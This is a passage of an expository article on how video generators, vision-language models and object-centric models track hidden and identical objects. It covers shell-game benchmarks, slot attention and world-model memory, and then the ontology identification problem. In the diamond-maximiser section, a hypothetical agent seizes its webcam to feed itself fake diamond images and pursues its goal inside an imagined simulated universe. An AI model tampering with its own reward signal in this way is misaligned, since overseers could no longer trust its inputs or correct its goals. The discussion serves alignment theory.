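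Lin also ran Matrix-Game 2.0 with the same actions from two different opening images. The runs still differed after the camera had turned away for 18 frames and come back, although the model attends directly to only the latest six frames. Some information about the opening must therefore have passed from frame to frame. This doesn't show that the model kept a usable record of any particular object, since any early difference can carry through a long chain of predictions.

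### Information that does not reach the picture

A video generator that shows the wrong outcome might still contain information about the right one. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* looks for such information in video diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise. To see how a model represents an existing video, the researchers ran its generating process backwards, from the video towards noise, and recorded the latent states along the way. They then trained linear probes on these states to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

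Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model were right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for probes on the smallest V-JEPA 2. Probes on the Wan model's compressed video input were right only half the time, so the information that the more accurate probes use must come from the model's own processing. Other researchers disagree about which kind of model does better on this task.

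These probes measure the model's response to a complete film that the model did not generate, including the frames in which an object fails to reappear. Researchers would have to probe a model while it generates a failed video to show that it represents the cat's correct position but draws the cat elsewhere.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used simulated films of rolling, colliding and flying objects to train linear probes on three video generators with 5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes read speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity from the generators' latent states. They worked best on a small patch around the object, between 1% and 2% of the whole latent state. In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, Joseph and colleagues could read a ball's motion from parts of the picture far from the ball. Kneifl and colleagues could also make a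 ball roll the other way by adding the probe's direction to the latent state, so the information affects what the model generates.

The patches also contain some information about the past. After a collision, a probe could still recover part of a ball's earlier speed, 67% as well as a probe on the frames before the collision in Wan 2.1 but only 10% as well in Open-Sora 2.0. Such a patch is something like an entry for one object, but it belongs to a region of the picture, and the objects in these experiments stayed in view. While a camera faces the bedroom wall, the cat has no patch. A record of the cat would have to be in the patches that show the wall or in those for the frames before the camera turned, and neither study looked for one there.

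## Tracking objects that look the same

A model can pass most of the tests so far without following one particular object. It can recognize a cat by its fur when the camera comes back, and when a ball reappears from a box, any ball counts as a success. Tests with identical objects rule this out because the model can't tell the objects apart by appearance. To know which of three identical cups has the ball under it, an observer must have followed that cup without a break since the ball disappeared.

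Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built VET-Bench on this principle to test vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures or video. In the 50 cups videos, one of three identical cups lifts to show a ball and comes down over it, and then pairs of cups trade places five times. In the 50 cards videos, the queen of hearts turns face down alongside two other cards with the same back, and then the cards trade places. Each video lasts about 12 seconds, and the model has to identify the final position of the ball or queen as left, middle or right. No single frame shows where the ball or queen is after the shuffle, or even that two objects are trading places.

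### How close together the frames must be

A video shows an unbroken path only if its frames are close enough together. Liu and Lee give a condition that guarantees this. Between one frame and the next, every object moves by at most some distance d, and any two objects in the same frame are more than 2d apart. In other words, no object moves as far as half the smallest gap between objects. It follows that an observer can always match the cups in two neighbouring frames:

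- A cup's new place is at most d from its old place.
- Every other cup's new place is more than 2d from the first cup's new place.
- Every other cup's new place is therefore more than 2d − d = d from the first cup's old place.

So exactly one cup in the new frame is within d of the old place, and it must be the same cup.

For example, one of the paths that Liu and Lee publish follows the queen from the middle to the right on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units. Each distance is the horizontal change plus the vertical change, as in their proof.

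| Time (seconds) | Across | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 504 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 431 |
| 2.0 | 571 | 306 |
| 2.5 | 664 | 293 |
| 3.0 | 735 | 389 |
| 3.5 | 750 | 504 |

At rest, neighbouring cards are 250 units apart, so each card must move less than 125 units between frames. From 1.5 to 2.0 seconds the queen moves 71 + 125 = 196 units, which exceeds this limit in a video with two frames per second. With eight frames per second, the same movement takes four steps of about 49 units each, well within the limit.

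When the condition is broken, an observer may still be able to track a card by using the direction in which it was already moving. But suppose the camera takes pictures only at 1.0 and 3.5 seconds, and in between the queen moves from the middle to the right and another card takes its place. Both pictures show three card backs in the same three positions, just as they would if no card had moved, so no model or person could tell the two cases apart. Matching each card to the nearest one in the next picture would wrongly place the queen in the middle. A kitchen camera that saves one picture every ten seconds could lose track of two identical medicine bottles in the same way.

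Objects that come too close together cause a similar problem. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) describes a shell game in which a network receives the coordinates of five identical cups, sorted by position. One cup lifts during each swap to make the swap visible. If both cups slid along the same line, the sorted coordinates could be the same whether the cups swapped places or met and turned back.

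### Near one in three

Liu and Lee tested 16 vision-language models in early 2026, and all scored close to 33% on VET-Bench, the rate expected from guessing. When no cups moved, most models were almost always right. A single swap made them much worse, and a few more brought them down to chance. With only two cups, they were right about half the time, which is also chance. They could evidently see the ball and recall where it had started, but could not follow the cup that hid it.

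The models' written explanations contain several kinds of mistake. Qwen3-VL wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions, so the ball must still be on the right. One would expect this mistake from a model with only an unlabelled state, like the one in the three-cups example. Gemini 3 Flash described seven swaps in a video where nothing moved.

Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher on an older set of filmed videos, the Perception Test, getting about 80% on its cup games. Liu and Lee found that some of these videos used transparent cups or cups of different colours or shapes, and others ended with someone lifting the cups and showing the answer. On the 65 videos with three identical cups, at least one swap and no such clues, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 31%, so most of its apparent ability to track had come from clues that made tracking unnecessary.

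### Later models, with and without written reasoning

Newer models do better than this, as long as they can write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives scores from *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The last column is for a different version of the game that shows each swap as a still image.

| Model | Reasoning first? | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | 50 swaps in still images |
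|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 32% | 38% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol | no | 30% | 26% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 84% | 92% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 96% | 100% | 34% | 40% |

Each five-swap test has 50 videos, so one video changes a score by two percentage points, and none of the direct-answer scores is clearly better than guessing. GPT-6 Sol gives the cleanest comparison because the same model goes from chance when it answers directly to 84% and 92% when it reasons first. Claude Opus 5.5 still struggles with longer games, falling to chance at 16 swaps.

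Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested two more models that reason before answering. GPT-5.5 was right on 94% of the cups videos and 96% of the cards videos, and GPT-6.1 was right on all of them. On 107 filtered cup games from the Perception Test, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. These videos were public before GPT-6.1's training, so it might have memorized the answers. To check this, Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos left to right, and GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3%. It was also right on all 56 of their new, unreleased cards videos.

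The original finding still holds for models that answer directly, and for the open models that Yang and colleagues tested. Open models from eight families, the largest with 397 billion parameters, scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench. Reasoning before answering did not help the open Qwen3-VL models, which stayed at 22% to 28%. Writing out the swaps helps only if the model can identify them correctly.

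### Four swaps by hand

Long games are difficult partly for a mathematical reason. A swap is a simple permutation, a rule for rearranging the cups, and a series of swaps combines into a single permutation. Suppose cups a, b and c start on the left, in the middle and on the right, with the ball under a.

| Swap | Order of cups | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c | left |
| 1. Left and middle | b, a, c | middle |
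| 2. Middle and right | b, c, a | right |
| 3. Left and right | a, c, b | left |
| 4. Left and middle | c, a, b | middle |

The order of the swaps matters. Making the same four swaps in reverse order puts the ball on the right, so counting how often each pair of cups traded places is not enough to find it.

Following the ball from row to row takes four steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Working on several swaps at once is quicker. Swaps 1 and 2 together send left to right, middle to left and right to middle, and swaps 3 and 4 together happen to do the same. Applying this rule twice sends left to right and then to middle, which is the correct answer, reached in two rounds of combining. Each round halves the number of rules that remain, so 16 swaps take four rounds and 1,024 take ten.

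The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve in this way, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Liu and Lee prove that tracking any fixed number of identical objects is in NC¹ if their distance condition holds and the objects are easy to locate in each frame. For five or more objects, they prove that the problem is also NC¹-complete, which means that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. They start from the known fact that combining permutations of five things is NC¹-complete, then turn each swap into a short piece of video in which one object passes above the other.

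A transformer that must answer immediately has a fixed number of layers, however long the video is. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions about their numerical precision, such networks can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, and most believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can track five identical objects correctly in videos of every length. Writing intermediate steps removes this obstacle, because the transformer runs through its layers again for each word it writes and can build on the previous result.

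### What the theorem does not explain

The theorem covers games of unlimited length and doesn't apply to any particular short game. With three cups there are three pairs to swap, so five swaps allow only 3⁵ = 243 sequences. A network of modest depth could in principle learn the right answer to each.

The hardness result also doesn't cover three cups, since it needs at least five objects. With two cups the calculation is even easier: the ball is where it started if the number of swaps is even, and in the other position if it is odd. A transformer of fixed depth can express that rule, yet the models Liu and Lee tested did no better than chance with two cups. They must have failed for another reason, such as not seeing the swaps or not having learned what to do with them.

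There is evidence for both. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) gives models the same swaps as short text commands or as pictures, which separates combining swaps from seeing them. It reports a gap between tracking from text and tracking from pictures. It also reports that reinforcement learning on one kind of input improved results for that kind, but not reliably for the other. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol did better on 50 swaps in still images than on 16 in moving video, so combining the swaps was probably not its main difficulty with the video.

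Liu and Lee trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 500 cups videos, giving it only the final answer to each. After 60 passes through the videos, its accuracy was still at chance. Ye and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, and also asked it for the ball's current position throughout each video. This model answered correctly in one word on every VET-Bench video. The two models differed in other ways too, including the amount of training data. But when Ye and colleagues trained their own modified version without the position questions, it stayed near chance.

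Depth limited the 4-billion-parameter model in longer games. It scored 37% on cups videos with 16 swaps. Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to read the ball's position during games shown as still images. For roughly every two additional swaps, the position became readable about one attention layer later. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps the probes could no longer find the ball. If each layer had done one round of combining swaps in pairs, eight layers would have been enough for 2⁸ = 256 swaps. The limit of about ten swaps therefore seems to come from both the model's depth and the slow method it learned.

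### Writing the path down

Liu and Lee's remedy was to have a model write out the target's whole path before answering. They used Molmo2, which could already track objects in video and list their coordinates. But when asked where the queen ended up, it answered "left" without tracking anything. They trained it further on 300 synthetic text examples, with no video, in which a list of times and coordinates came before the answer. The training took three minutes on one graphics processor. The model then wrote the target's position for every half second, as in the table of the queen's path above, and read the answer from the last entry. It was right on 92% of the cups videos and 90% of the cards videos.

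The training taught the model to use a tracking ability it already had, since it was too brief to teach the model much about seeing cups move. The model also now records the target's location in text, where a person can check it, instead of in its latent state. When the model makes a mistake, the written path often jumps from one cup to another that looks the same.

The method does not work everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that the same model scored only 32.7% on the 107 real cup games. Ye and colleagues reported that it scored 70% on synthetic video with 16 swaps.

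Yang and colleagues moved the tracking out of the vision-language model and into a separate program, SAM2.1, which follows every cup and gives it a number. The model only has to identify which numbered cup the ball was under just after it disappeared. The system then finds where that cup ended up and gives the model this fact as text. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this solved every VET-Bench video. The same model scored 28% on the cups videos when asked where the ball was at the end, with the numbered cups still drawn on the video. Showing the model the video again alongside the correct facts about the tracks reduced its score from 100% to 38%, because it relied on its own interpretation of the video instead.

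An external tracker also has weaknesses. On the real cup games, the system reached only about 52% accuracy with Qwen models. In one failure, two hands crossed the cups and the tracker merged two cups into one. The system lowered GPT-6.1's accuracy from 92.5% to 71.0%. A robot built this way could still guard the wrong bottle if its tracker switched bottles while a hand covered both, even if every later step worked correctly.

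### Keeping the place inside the network

The model can also track the object internally. Ye and colleagues changed the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model so that each attention layer reads its own outputs for earlier frames as well as its inputs. A layer can then take the ball's last position, apply the latest swap and use the result for later frames. The number of updates grows with the length of the video instead of being limited by the number of layers.

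After training on cups videos with at most eight swaps, this model scored 91% on videos with 16. After training on still-image games with up to 30 swaps, it scored 99% on games with 50 and 84% on games with 100. It still answered with one word. Throughout the 100-swap games, a linear probe placed just after the fourth attention layer could read the ball's position with an average accuracy of 94% to 96%.

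An intervention shows that the model uses this stored state. Partway through one game, Ye and colleagues replaced the model's memory with its memory from another game. In 98% of cases, the model then gave the answers that would have been right for the other game. This is much stronger evidence than a correct final answer, because it identifies a part of the latent state that carries the ball's position forward and determines the model's answers. That part does the same job as the number p in the three-cups example.

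On general questions about the Perception Test videos, the modified model scored 1.8 points lower than the ordinary one after the same training. It did better on some questions about the state after an action, but 7.7 points worse on questions about the order of events. Ye and colleagues suggest that it keeps the latest state in place of earlier details. Those details could matter for a goal such as "return the cup I lent you", because the loan is an earlier event.

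### How many objects people can follow

People find a five-swap game with one ball easy, according to Liu and Lee. They have more trouble tracking several targets at once. Early experiments suggested a fixed limit of about four, but *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* describes later evidence that the limit falls as speed rises, from up to eight or nine slow objects to perhaps only one very fast one. According to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, people also do worse when targets come close to each other or to other objects, or when the targets are all in the same half of the visual field. Researchers disagree about whether speed itself makes tracking harder or whether people confuse fast objects because they pass close to other objects more often.

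*Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* distinguishes these experiments from multiple identity tracking, where people also have to know which target is which. Pailian and colleagues tested something similar with hidden objects in *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, using a version of the shell game. They put two to four woollen pompoms of different colours under opaque cups, swapped pairs of cups up to four times, and then asked adults, children aged six to eight and a Grey parrot called Griffin where one colour was.

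*Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that Griffin, a parrot, did about as well as the people with two pompoms. With three, Griffin did better than the children, and also better than the adults as the number of swaps grew. Griffin's accuracy fell when there were four cups and more than two swaps.

The recurrent model of Ye and colleagues can handle many more swaps on its own version of the task. Each game hid up to three balls under three or five cups, and the question about one of the balls came only at the end. After 50 swaps, the model was right at least 87% of the time. But it had trained on thousands of such games, while Griffin had watched three example trials.

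## Models with objects built in

The networks in the preceding sections had to develop any record of objects during training. Engineers can instead build a place for objects into the model. Some give it a fixed set of vectors, called slots, and train each slot to represent one object. Others give a video generator a memory of the scene, which it uses to draw each new view. In a third design, an ordinary program keeps a list of objects and the network only draws them. A goal such as "return the cup I lent you" needs a part of the model that keeps representing that same cup, and the designs differ in whether they provide one.

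### Two early systems

ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues presented in 2019, turned each frame into a list of roughly shaped objects and used a physics simulator to predict where they would go. Its surprise score rose when a new frame did not match the prediction, such as when a screen came down and an object was missing. PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, learned its physics from about 28 hours of artificial video. Its surprise score was higher for several kinds of impossible event from infant research, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other. A version without separate codes for objects did much worse.

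Both systems had help finding objects. ADEPT's detector learned from labelled images, and Piloto and colleagues supplied PLATO with the outlines of objects and their tracks from frame to frame. PLATO's results are therefore good evidence that a separate code for each object makes physics easier to learn, but not that a network can learn on its own which object is which.

### How slot attention works

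Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a way to find objects without labels. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes it as a competition between slots to explain parts of the image. For a picture of a bottle and a cup, it works like this:

- An encoder divides the picture into patches and describes each patch with a vector.
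- For every patch, the model computes how well each slot matches it and turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. If one slot has a share of 0.9 in a patch, only 0.1 is left for the others.
- Each slot receives an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
- The model repeats the matching and updating a few times. A slot that began with a slightly larger share of the bottle can end up with nearly all of it.
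- A decoder rebuilds the picture, or a description of it, from the slots. Training reduces the error.

In symbols, let m_{nk} be the match between patch n and slot k, and let v_n be the content of the patch:

a_{nk} = exp(m_{nk}) / Σ_j exp(m_{nj})

w_{nk} = a_{nk} / Σ_i a_{ik}

update for slot k = Σ_n w_{nk} v_n

The first line divides each patch among the slots. The second rescales each slot's shares so they add up to 1 over the whole picture.

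Nothing in this procedure connects the slots of one frame with those of the next. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a model trained on still images may put the same objects into its slots in a different order each time. To prevent this, it starts each frame from the previous frame's slots. Models made for video include this step. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists some early ones: SAVi learned by predicting how each part of the picture moves, SAVi++ by predicting depth, and STEVE worked on real-world video.

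### How slots trade objects

Locatello and colleagues call slots exchangeable, because any slot can represent any object. If the bottle's slot and the cup's slot swap contents, a decoder that treats the slots as an unordered set produces the same picture, so the reconstruction error does not change. As with the three cups, a model can produce accurate pictures without the right labels. SlotContrast, a model from 2025, therefore has a second training objective, which rewards each slot for resembling itself in the previous frame more than it resembles any other slot.

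This objective is not enough when something hides the object. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. Every frame still updates the kayaker's slot, so the slot drifts towards the hull and loses its description of the kayaker. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them.

Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSEE* that the rescaling step makes this worse. Suppose a visible bottle's slot has a share of 0.9 in each of 20 patches. Once something hides the bottle, the slot might have a share of only 0.02 in each of 20 patches. The rescaled weights are 1/20 in both cases, so the slot changes as much as before, but the new content comes from things other than the bottle.

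Nguyen and colleagues add a gate, α, that can freeze a slot. If c_t is the new content that slot attention proposes at frame t, the slot becomes:

s_t = α_t c_t + (1 − α_t) s_{t−1}

The gate has to close almost completely for a slot to retain its description of an object through a long occlusion. If α stays at 0.1 for ten frames, the old description keeps a weight of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, compared with about 0.90 if α stays at 0.01. The gate also reduces the slot's contribution to reconstructing the image, because training would otherwise push a hidden object's slot to help reconstruct whatever is visible. Nguyen and colleagues report large improvements on long videos in which objects often hide one another.

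A frozen slot's position still becomes outdated if the hidden object moves. Paudel and colleagues split each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and four for position. Their system, iSEE, treats an object as hidden when its slot receives much less attention around the object's last position than it did earlier in the film. It then holds the appearance fixed while a separate component, the walker, keeps estimating the position. The walker learns only from where objects reappear, without labels.

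Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on computer-generated films in which cones can cover a target object and carry it away. With a still camera, iSEE assigned the target to its own slot again after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. Such a slot is close to what Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs called an object file.

Identical objects are a harder case. The walker's training relies on the held appearance to bring the right object back to the slot. If two identical bottles come out from behind a screen, both match the held appearance equally well, so only the estimated position can tell them apart. A wrong match would also train the walker on a wrong path. The target in the test films has a distinctive look, so the 86% is little evidence of how iSEE would do with two identical bottles.

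### Planning with slots

Slot errors matter more once a model uses slots to predict the future. If the bottle and the cup trade slots between two frames, the predictor's training data shows each turning into the other. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) argues that keeping each object in the same slot over time matters more for a world model than outlining objects accurately in each frame. The paper builds on C-JEPA, a world model that learns how objects interact by predicting some slots from the others, and replaces C-JEPA's slot encoder with SlotContrast to make the slots more consistent.

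*SCOUT* (2026) plans around objects that the robot cannot see. It represents each possible object with a slot of seven numbers: three for the object's centre, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. A fixed number of slots is reserved for hidden objects. These start from learned guesses, which the network refines using the visible objects, so they can represent things the robot has never seen. This is useful for reaching into a crowded cupboard. But the seven numbers cannot record that a particular bottle was the one in the parent's hand. A goal about that bottle would have to refer to its slot, and would follow the bottle only as long as the slot did.

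### The building that comes back

Video generators need a different kind of memory, because they have to redraw places when the camera returns. In *From Pixels to States*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories that store past observations from memories that estimate the current state of the world. In their example, a player demolishes a building, leaves, and comes back. A generator that relies on stored views may redraw the building intact.

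Even if the demolition took place on camera and the memory held views from before and after it, a system that looks for views by camera position might still retrieve an old one. There is also a reason to prefer old views, because a generator's mistakes build up over time and its earliest picture of a place is often the cleanest as well as the most out of date.

*Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores static scenery separately from moving things to avoid stale objects. It uses estimated depth to place patches of past frames in a 3D space, then retrieves those that should be visible from the new viewpoint. Before storing a frame, it looks for people, vehicles, animals and other things that commonly move. It projects each one's outline into another frame and checks whether it matches the outline there. The memory excludes things that have moved, because they could otherwise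 reappear as ghosts or duplicates.

The player's character has a separate record made from four fixed reference images, but other moving things have none. The filter uses motion to identify scenery, so a parked car counts as scenery. If someone drives the car away while the camera faces elsewhere, the model could use its old patches to put it back.

### Worlds that run on out of view

*Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes PERSIST, a system that predicts a 3D grid of blocks around the player instead of storing views. One network predicts the next grid from recent grids, pictures and the player's actions, and another draws what the camera should see. In one example, a cave fills with water while nobody is looking. In another, water from off screen flows onto the player. These are selected examples, so they show that the grid can change out of view but not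 how often it changes correctly.

PERSIST's training data labels each block by kind, such as stone or water, so its grid describes what is at each place, like the 64 squares of an Othello board. If two identical blocks trade places, the grid stays the same, so it can't ground a goal about one particular block. The grid spans only 48 blocks along each side and moves with the player, so distant things drop out of it. Training also needs the true 3D contents of the game, which ordinary video does not include.

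*LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate records of things that change. The paper begins with the example of a dog that is eating when the camera turns away and should have finished when the camera turns back. The system stores the background as a 3D point cloud. When it detects something active, such as the dog, it sets up a "monitor" there, which keeps generating a local video after the main camera turns away. When the camera returns, the system can show the dog in its current state.

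Duan and colleagues tested this on 400 sequences from 100 scenes. On the first return to the same viewpoint, a language model judged that LiveWorld's events matched the script 59% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of three other systems. Without the monitors' updates, LiveWorld's figure was 19%. But each monitor also receives the scripted event, such as the dog finishing its meal, so the test measures whether LiveWorld can carry out an event out of view, not whether it can predict it. LiveWorld also runs at most three monitors and drops the one farthest from the viewer when it needs another, so it could lose track of a goal's object in a scene with more than three moving things.

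*Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (2026) describes a model that updates a panorama of its whole surroundings and draws the visible part from it, so it doesn't have to choose which things to monitor. The training stage that teaches this updating raised the model's score for the state of things when they come back into view by only 0.029.

### A memory that moves with the object

All these memories can lose track of an object's appearance when it moves, because they connect appearance with a place or a view. Shin, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *A Mesh to Remember*, connect it with the object's surface instead. Their system, M2R, receives a mesh, a 3D model of each object's shape without colours or textures. For a visible point x on object o at time t, it stores what it draws under this address:

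(o, ⌊T_o(t) x / s⌋)

T_o(t) converts the point's position in the room into a position on the object, and s is the size of the small cells that divide the surface. A mark on the rim of a bin keeps the same address when the bin moves.

In one test, a bin moves from A to B while the camera is pointed elsewhere. GEN3C, which stores appearance by position in the room, still draws the bin at A and draws nothing at B. M2R draws it only at B. For each cell, M2R keeps both the first observation, to stop errors from building up, and the latest, to reflect changes.

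Shin and colleagues also reopened drawers and doors in simulated homes and scored whether the contents looked the same as before. M2R scored 91.5 out of 100, and the next best system scored 34.7. For objects that might have moved, M2R scored 86.0 and Matrix-Game 3.5 scored 28.0. The drawer result comes from only 24 camera paths, but the gap is large.

These scores measure memory for appearance. M2R doesn't have to work out where a hidden bin has gone, because the mesh gives its current position and the number o identifies it. The particular object a goal refers to is therefore represented in the mesh, outside the network. If the mesh has the wrong bottle in the drawer, M2R will draw the wrong bottle there.

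### Objects in a program

Several recent systems put the rest of the world's state into a program too. *Programmable World Model* runs the world as code and converts its state into a spatial guide for a video generator. In Code World Model, a coding agent maintains the state and turns it into a rough video, which a video generator redraws.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRuler*, use a graph in which each object has a permanent identity, a set of properties and a location. Other entries in the graph are rules. In one example, the player can open a door only with a key that a monster leaves behind when the player kills it. If u_t is the player's action and e_t is evidence of an event in the video, the program updates the state X by the rules:

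X_{t+1} = Execute(X_t, u_t, e_t)

If a switch opens a gate that the player cannot see, the graph immediately records that the gate is open. Two gates that look identical remain separate entries. The program can track identity exactly because it never has to infer identity from a picture.

The picture can still be wrong, because WorldRuler has to find the part of the image where each object belongs and make the generator draw its recorded state there. Zhai and colleagues tested whether objects that had changed off screen looked right when they first came into view, and WorldRuler succeeded only 29.7% of the time. The success rate fell to 20.6% when the researchers replaced its updated links between entries and images with fixed ones.

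Their test of Code World Model shows the same gap more starkly. In simulated indoor scenes, it had the right objects in 93.8% of cases but showed the required change in only 3.8%, compared with 98.6% and 58.5% for WorldRuler. A language model scored the videos, and any uncertain answer counted as a failure. In Shin and colleagues' drawer test, a rough shape in the right place was not enough to preserve an object's identity. Code World Model drew a loaf of bread where there had been a cup, although it had the same geometry both times.

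A list also covers only the objects that have been added to it. WorldRuler builds its first entries from the opening image, the available geometry and the user's rules. If the video generator later adds a cup to a shelf, no rule or goal can refer to that cup until it has an entry. Each entry records only the properties that the designers chose, so a cup's entry may include its place on the shelf but omit the chip on its rim.

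### Which design gives a goal something to refer to

Kim treats representing persistent entities and preserving hidden information as separate roles for a latent state. The designs above show that a system can do one without the other. Early slot models had a separate vector for each visible object but could lose it when the object was occluded, while PERSIST can keep hidden water flowing without representing any individual object.

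| Design | Permanence | Identity | Unforeseen objects | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object slots | Depends on protecting the slot while its object is hidden | Slots can trade objects, especially similar ones | A free slot can pick them up without a label | Position may be readable, but appearance is unlabelled numbers |
| Stored views | Keeps things that have since moved or gone | None beyond how things look and where they were | Included once the camera has seen them | No list of objects |
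| Running estimates | Lasts within a limited region or for a few things | None in PERSIST's grid; LiveWorld has a record for each monitored scene | PERSIST is limited to known kinds of block; LiveWorld relies on a detector | PERSIST's blocks can be read and edited |
| Explicit state | Exact in the record, but not always in the picture | Exact for listed things | Missing until something adds them | Readable and editable |

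In a generated world, an explicit record is the clearest choice for a goal about one cup, because the record determines what is true there. If WorldRuler's video shows a gate closed when the graph lists it as open, the system keeps the graph's version and tries to correct later frames. A kitchen robot can't do the same, because its list is wrong if it has the tablets in the drawer and the camera shows them in the child's hand.

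The robot still needs a tracker to connect each entry with a real object, and if the tracker confuses the two medicine bottles, it will put correct-looking information under the wrong entry. The list is easier to correct than slots are, because a parent can read "full bottle: kitchen table", see the mistake and change the entry to "drawer". With slots, someone would first have to find out which vector stood for the bottle.

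## Attaching a goal to a model that was learned

A parent can correct a written list of bottles because the list's designers decided what each entry would mean. In a learned model, training determines what the numbers in the latent state mean, and further training can change their meaning. This makes it much harder to attach a goal to the right part of the model and keep it there, a problem called ontology identification.

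### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* introduces the problem through the example of a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example avoids disputes about values because the amount of diamond can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. How to write the machine's program is still an open problem, even if the machine has unlimited computing power.

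Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into the inputs it receives. It relies most on simple programs that have predicted its past inputs well. If the agent has a webcam, its designers know that a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's next bits, but they don't know how the program represents anything else. The program might contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

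A reward for pictures of diamonds would fail in the same way as the kitchen camera goal, because the agent could build a second machine that takes over the webcam and supplies those pictures.

Suppose instead that the designers allow only models they can read. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, as physicists did in about 1900. In every model the agent may consider, the world consists of atoms, carbon atoms have the type number 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is now easy to write:

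U = number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms

Then the agent sees experimental results that depend on nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would count atoms of that kind as carbon. This agent can't, because its models contain only indivisible atoms. The simplest model it can form that fits the results is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. Arbital notes that it isn't obvious what the agent would then do.

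U counts type-6 atoms, and models with nuclei in them have none, so allowing those models is not enough. Someone also has to supply a rule for rewriting the goal in the new terms, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. The rule has to settle new cases that the old goal leaves open, such as whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Choosing a sortal raises the same kind of question, such as whether a crushed car is still a car.

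New physics is an extreme case. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to appear much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. For the kitchen robot, a month of further training on new video might be enough to cause it.

A commenter on the entry argues that the difficulty comes from the toy example, because hardly anyone would specify a real goal by writing a definition over a hand-made model of the world. If an agent learned from its perceptions what a programmer is, it could use the same learning process to find programmers under the new physics. This is a strong objection to treating the atom-counting agent as typical, since current models learn nearly all their concepts from data. The objection is weaker for particular objects, because relearning the concept "bottle" would not identify which bottle the robot's old goal referred to. The commenter also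 accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

### From four cells to five

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a partial answer, with a procedure for translating a goal between two models that each have a small, finite number of states. Both models must use the same actions and sensor readings.

The old and new models each specify the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure searches for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If the old goal U assigns a value to each old state, the translated goal Uφ assigns each new state the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

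To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and chooses the pair that makes this total as small as possible:

J = Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. The sensor terms follow the paper's explanation because its printed formula has an extra map in each that doesn't fit. The first term compares two ways of predicting an action's effect: using the new model directly, or translating the new state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the result back. If the old and new models behave alike under φ and ψ, the total is small.

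In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the maps from ten random starting points, and the first five columns below show the φ from the best result. The last two columns apply it to the original goal and to a second goal, standing in old cell 3.

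| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Goal: right end | Goal: old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
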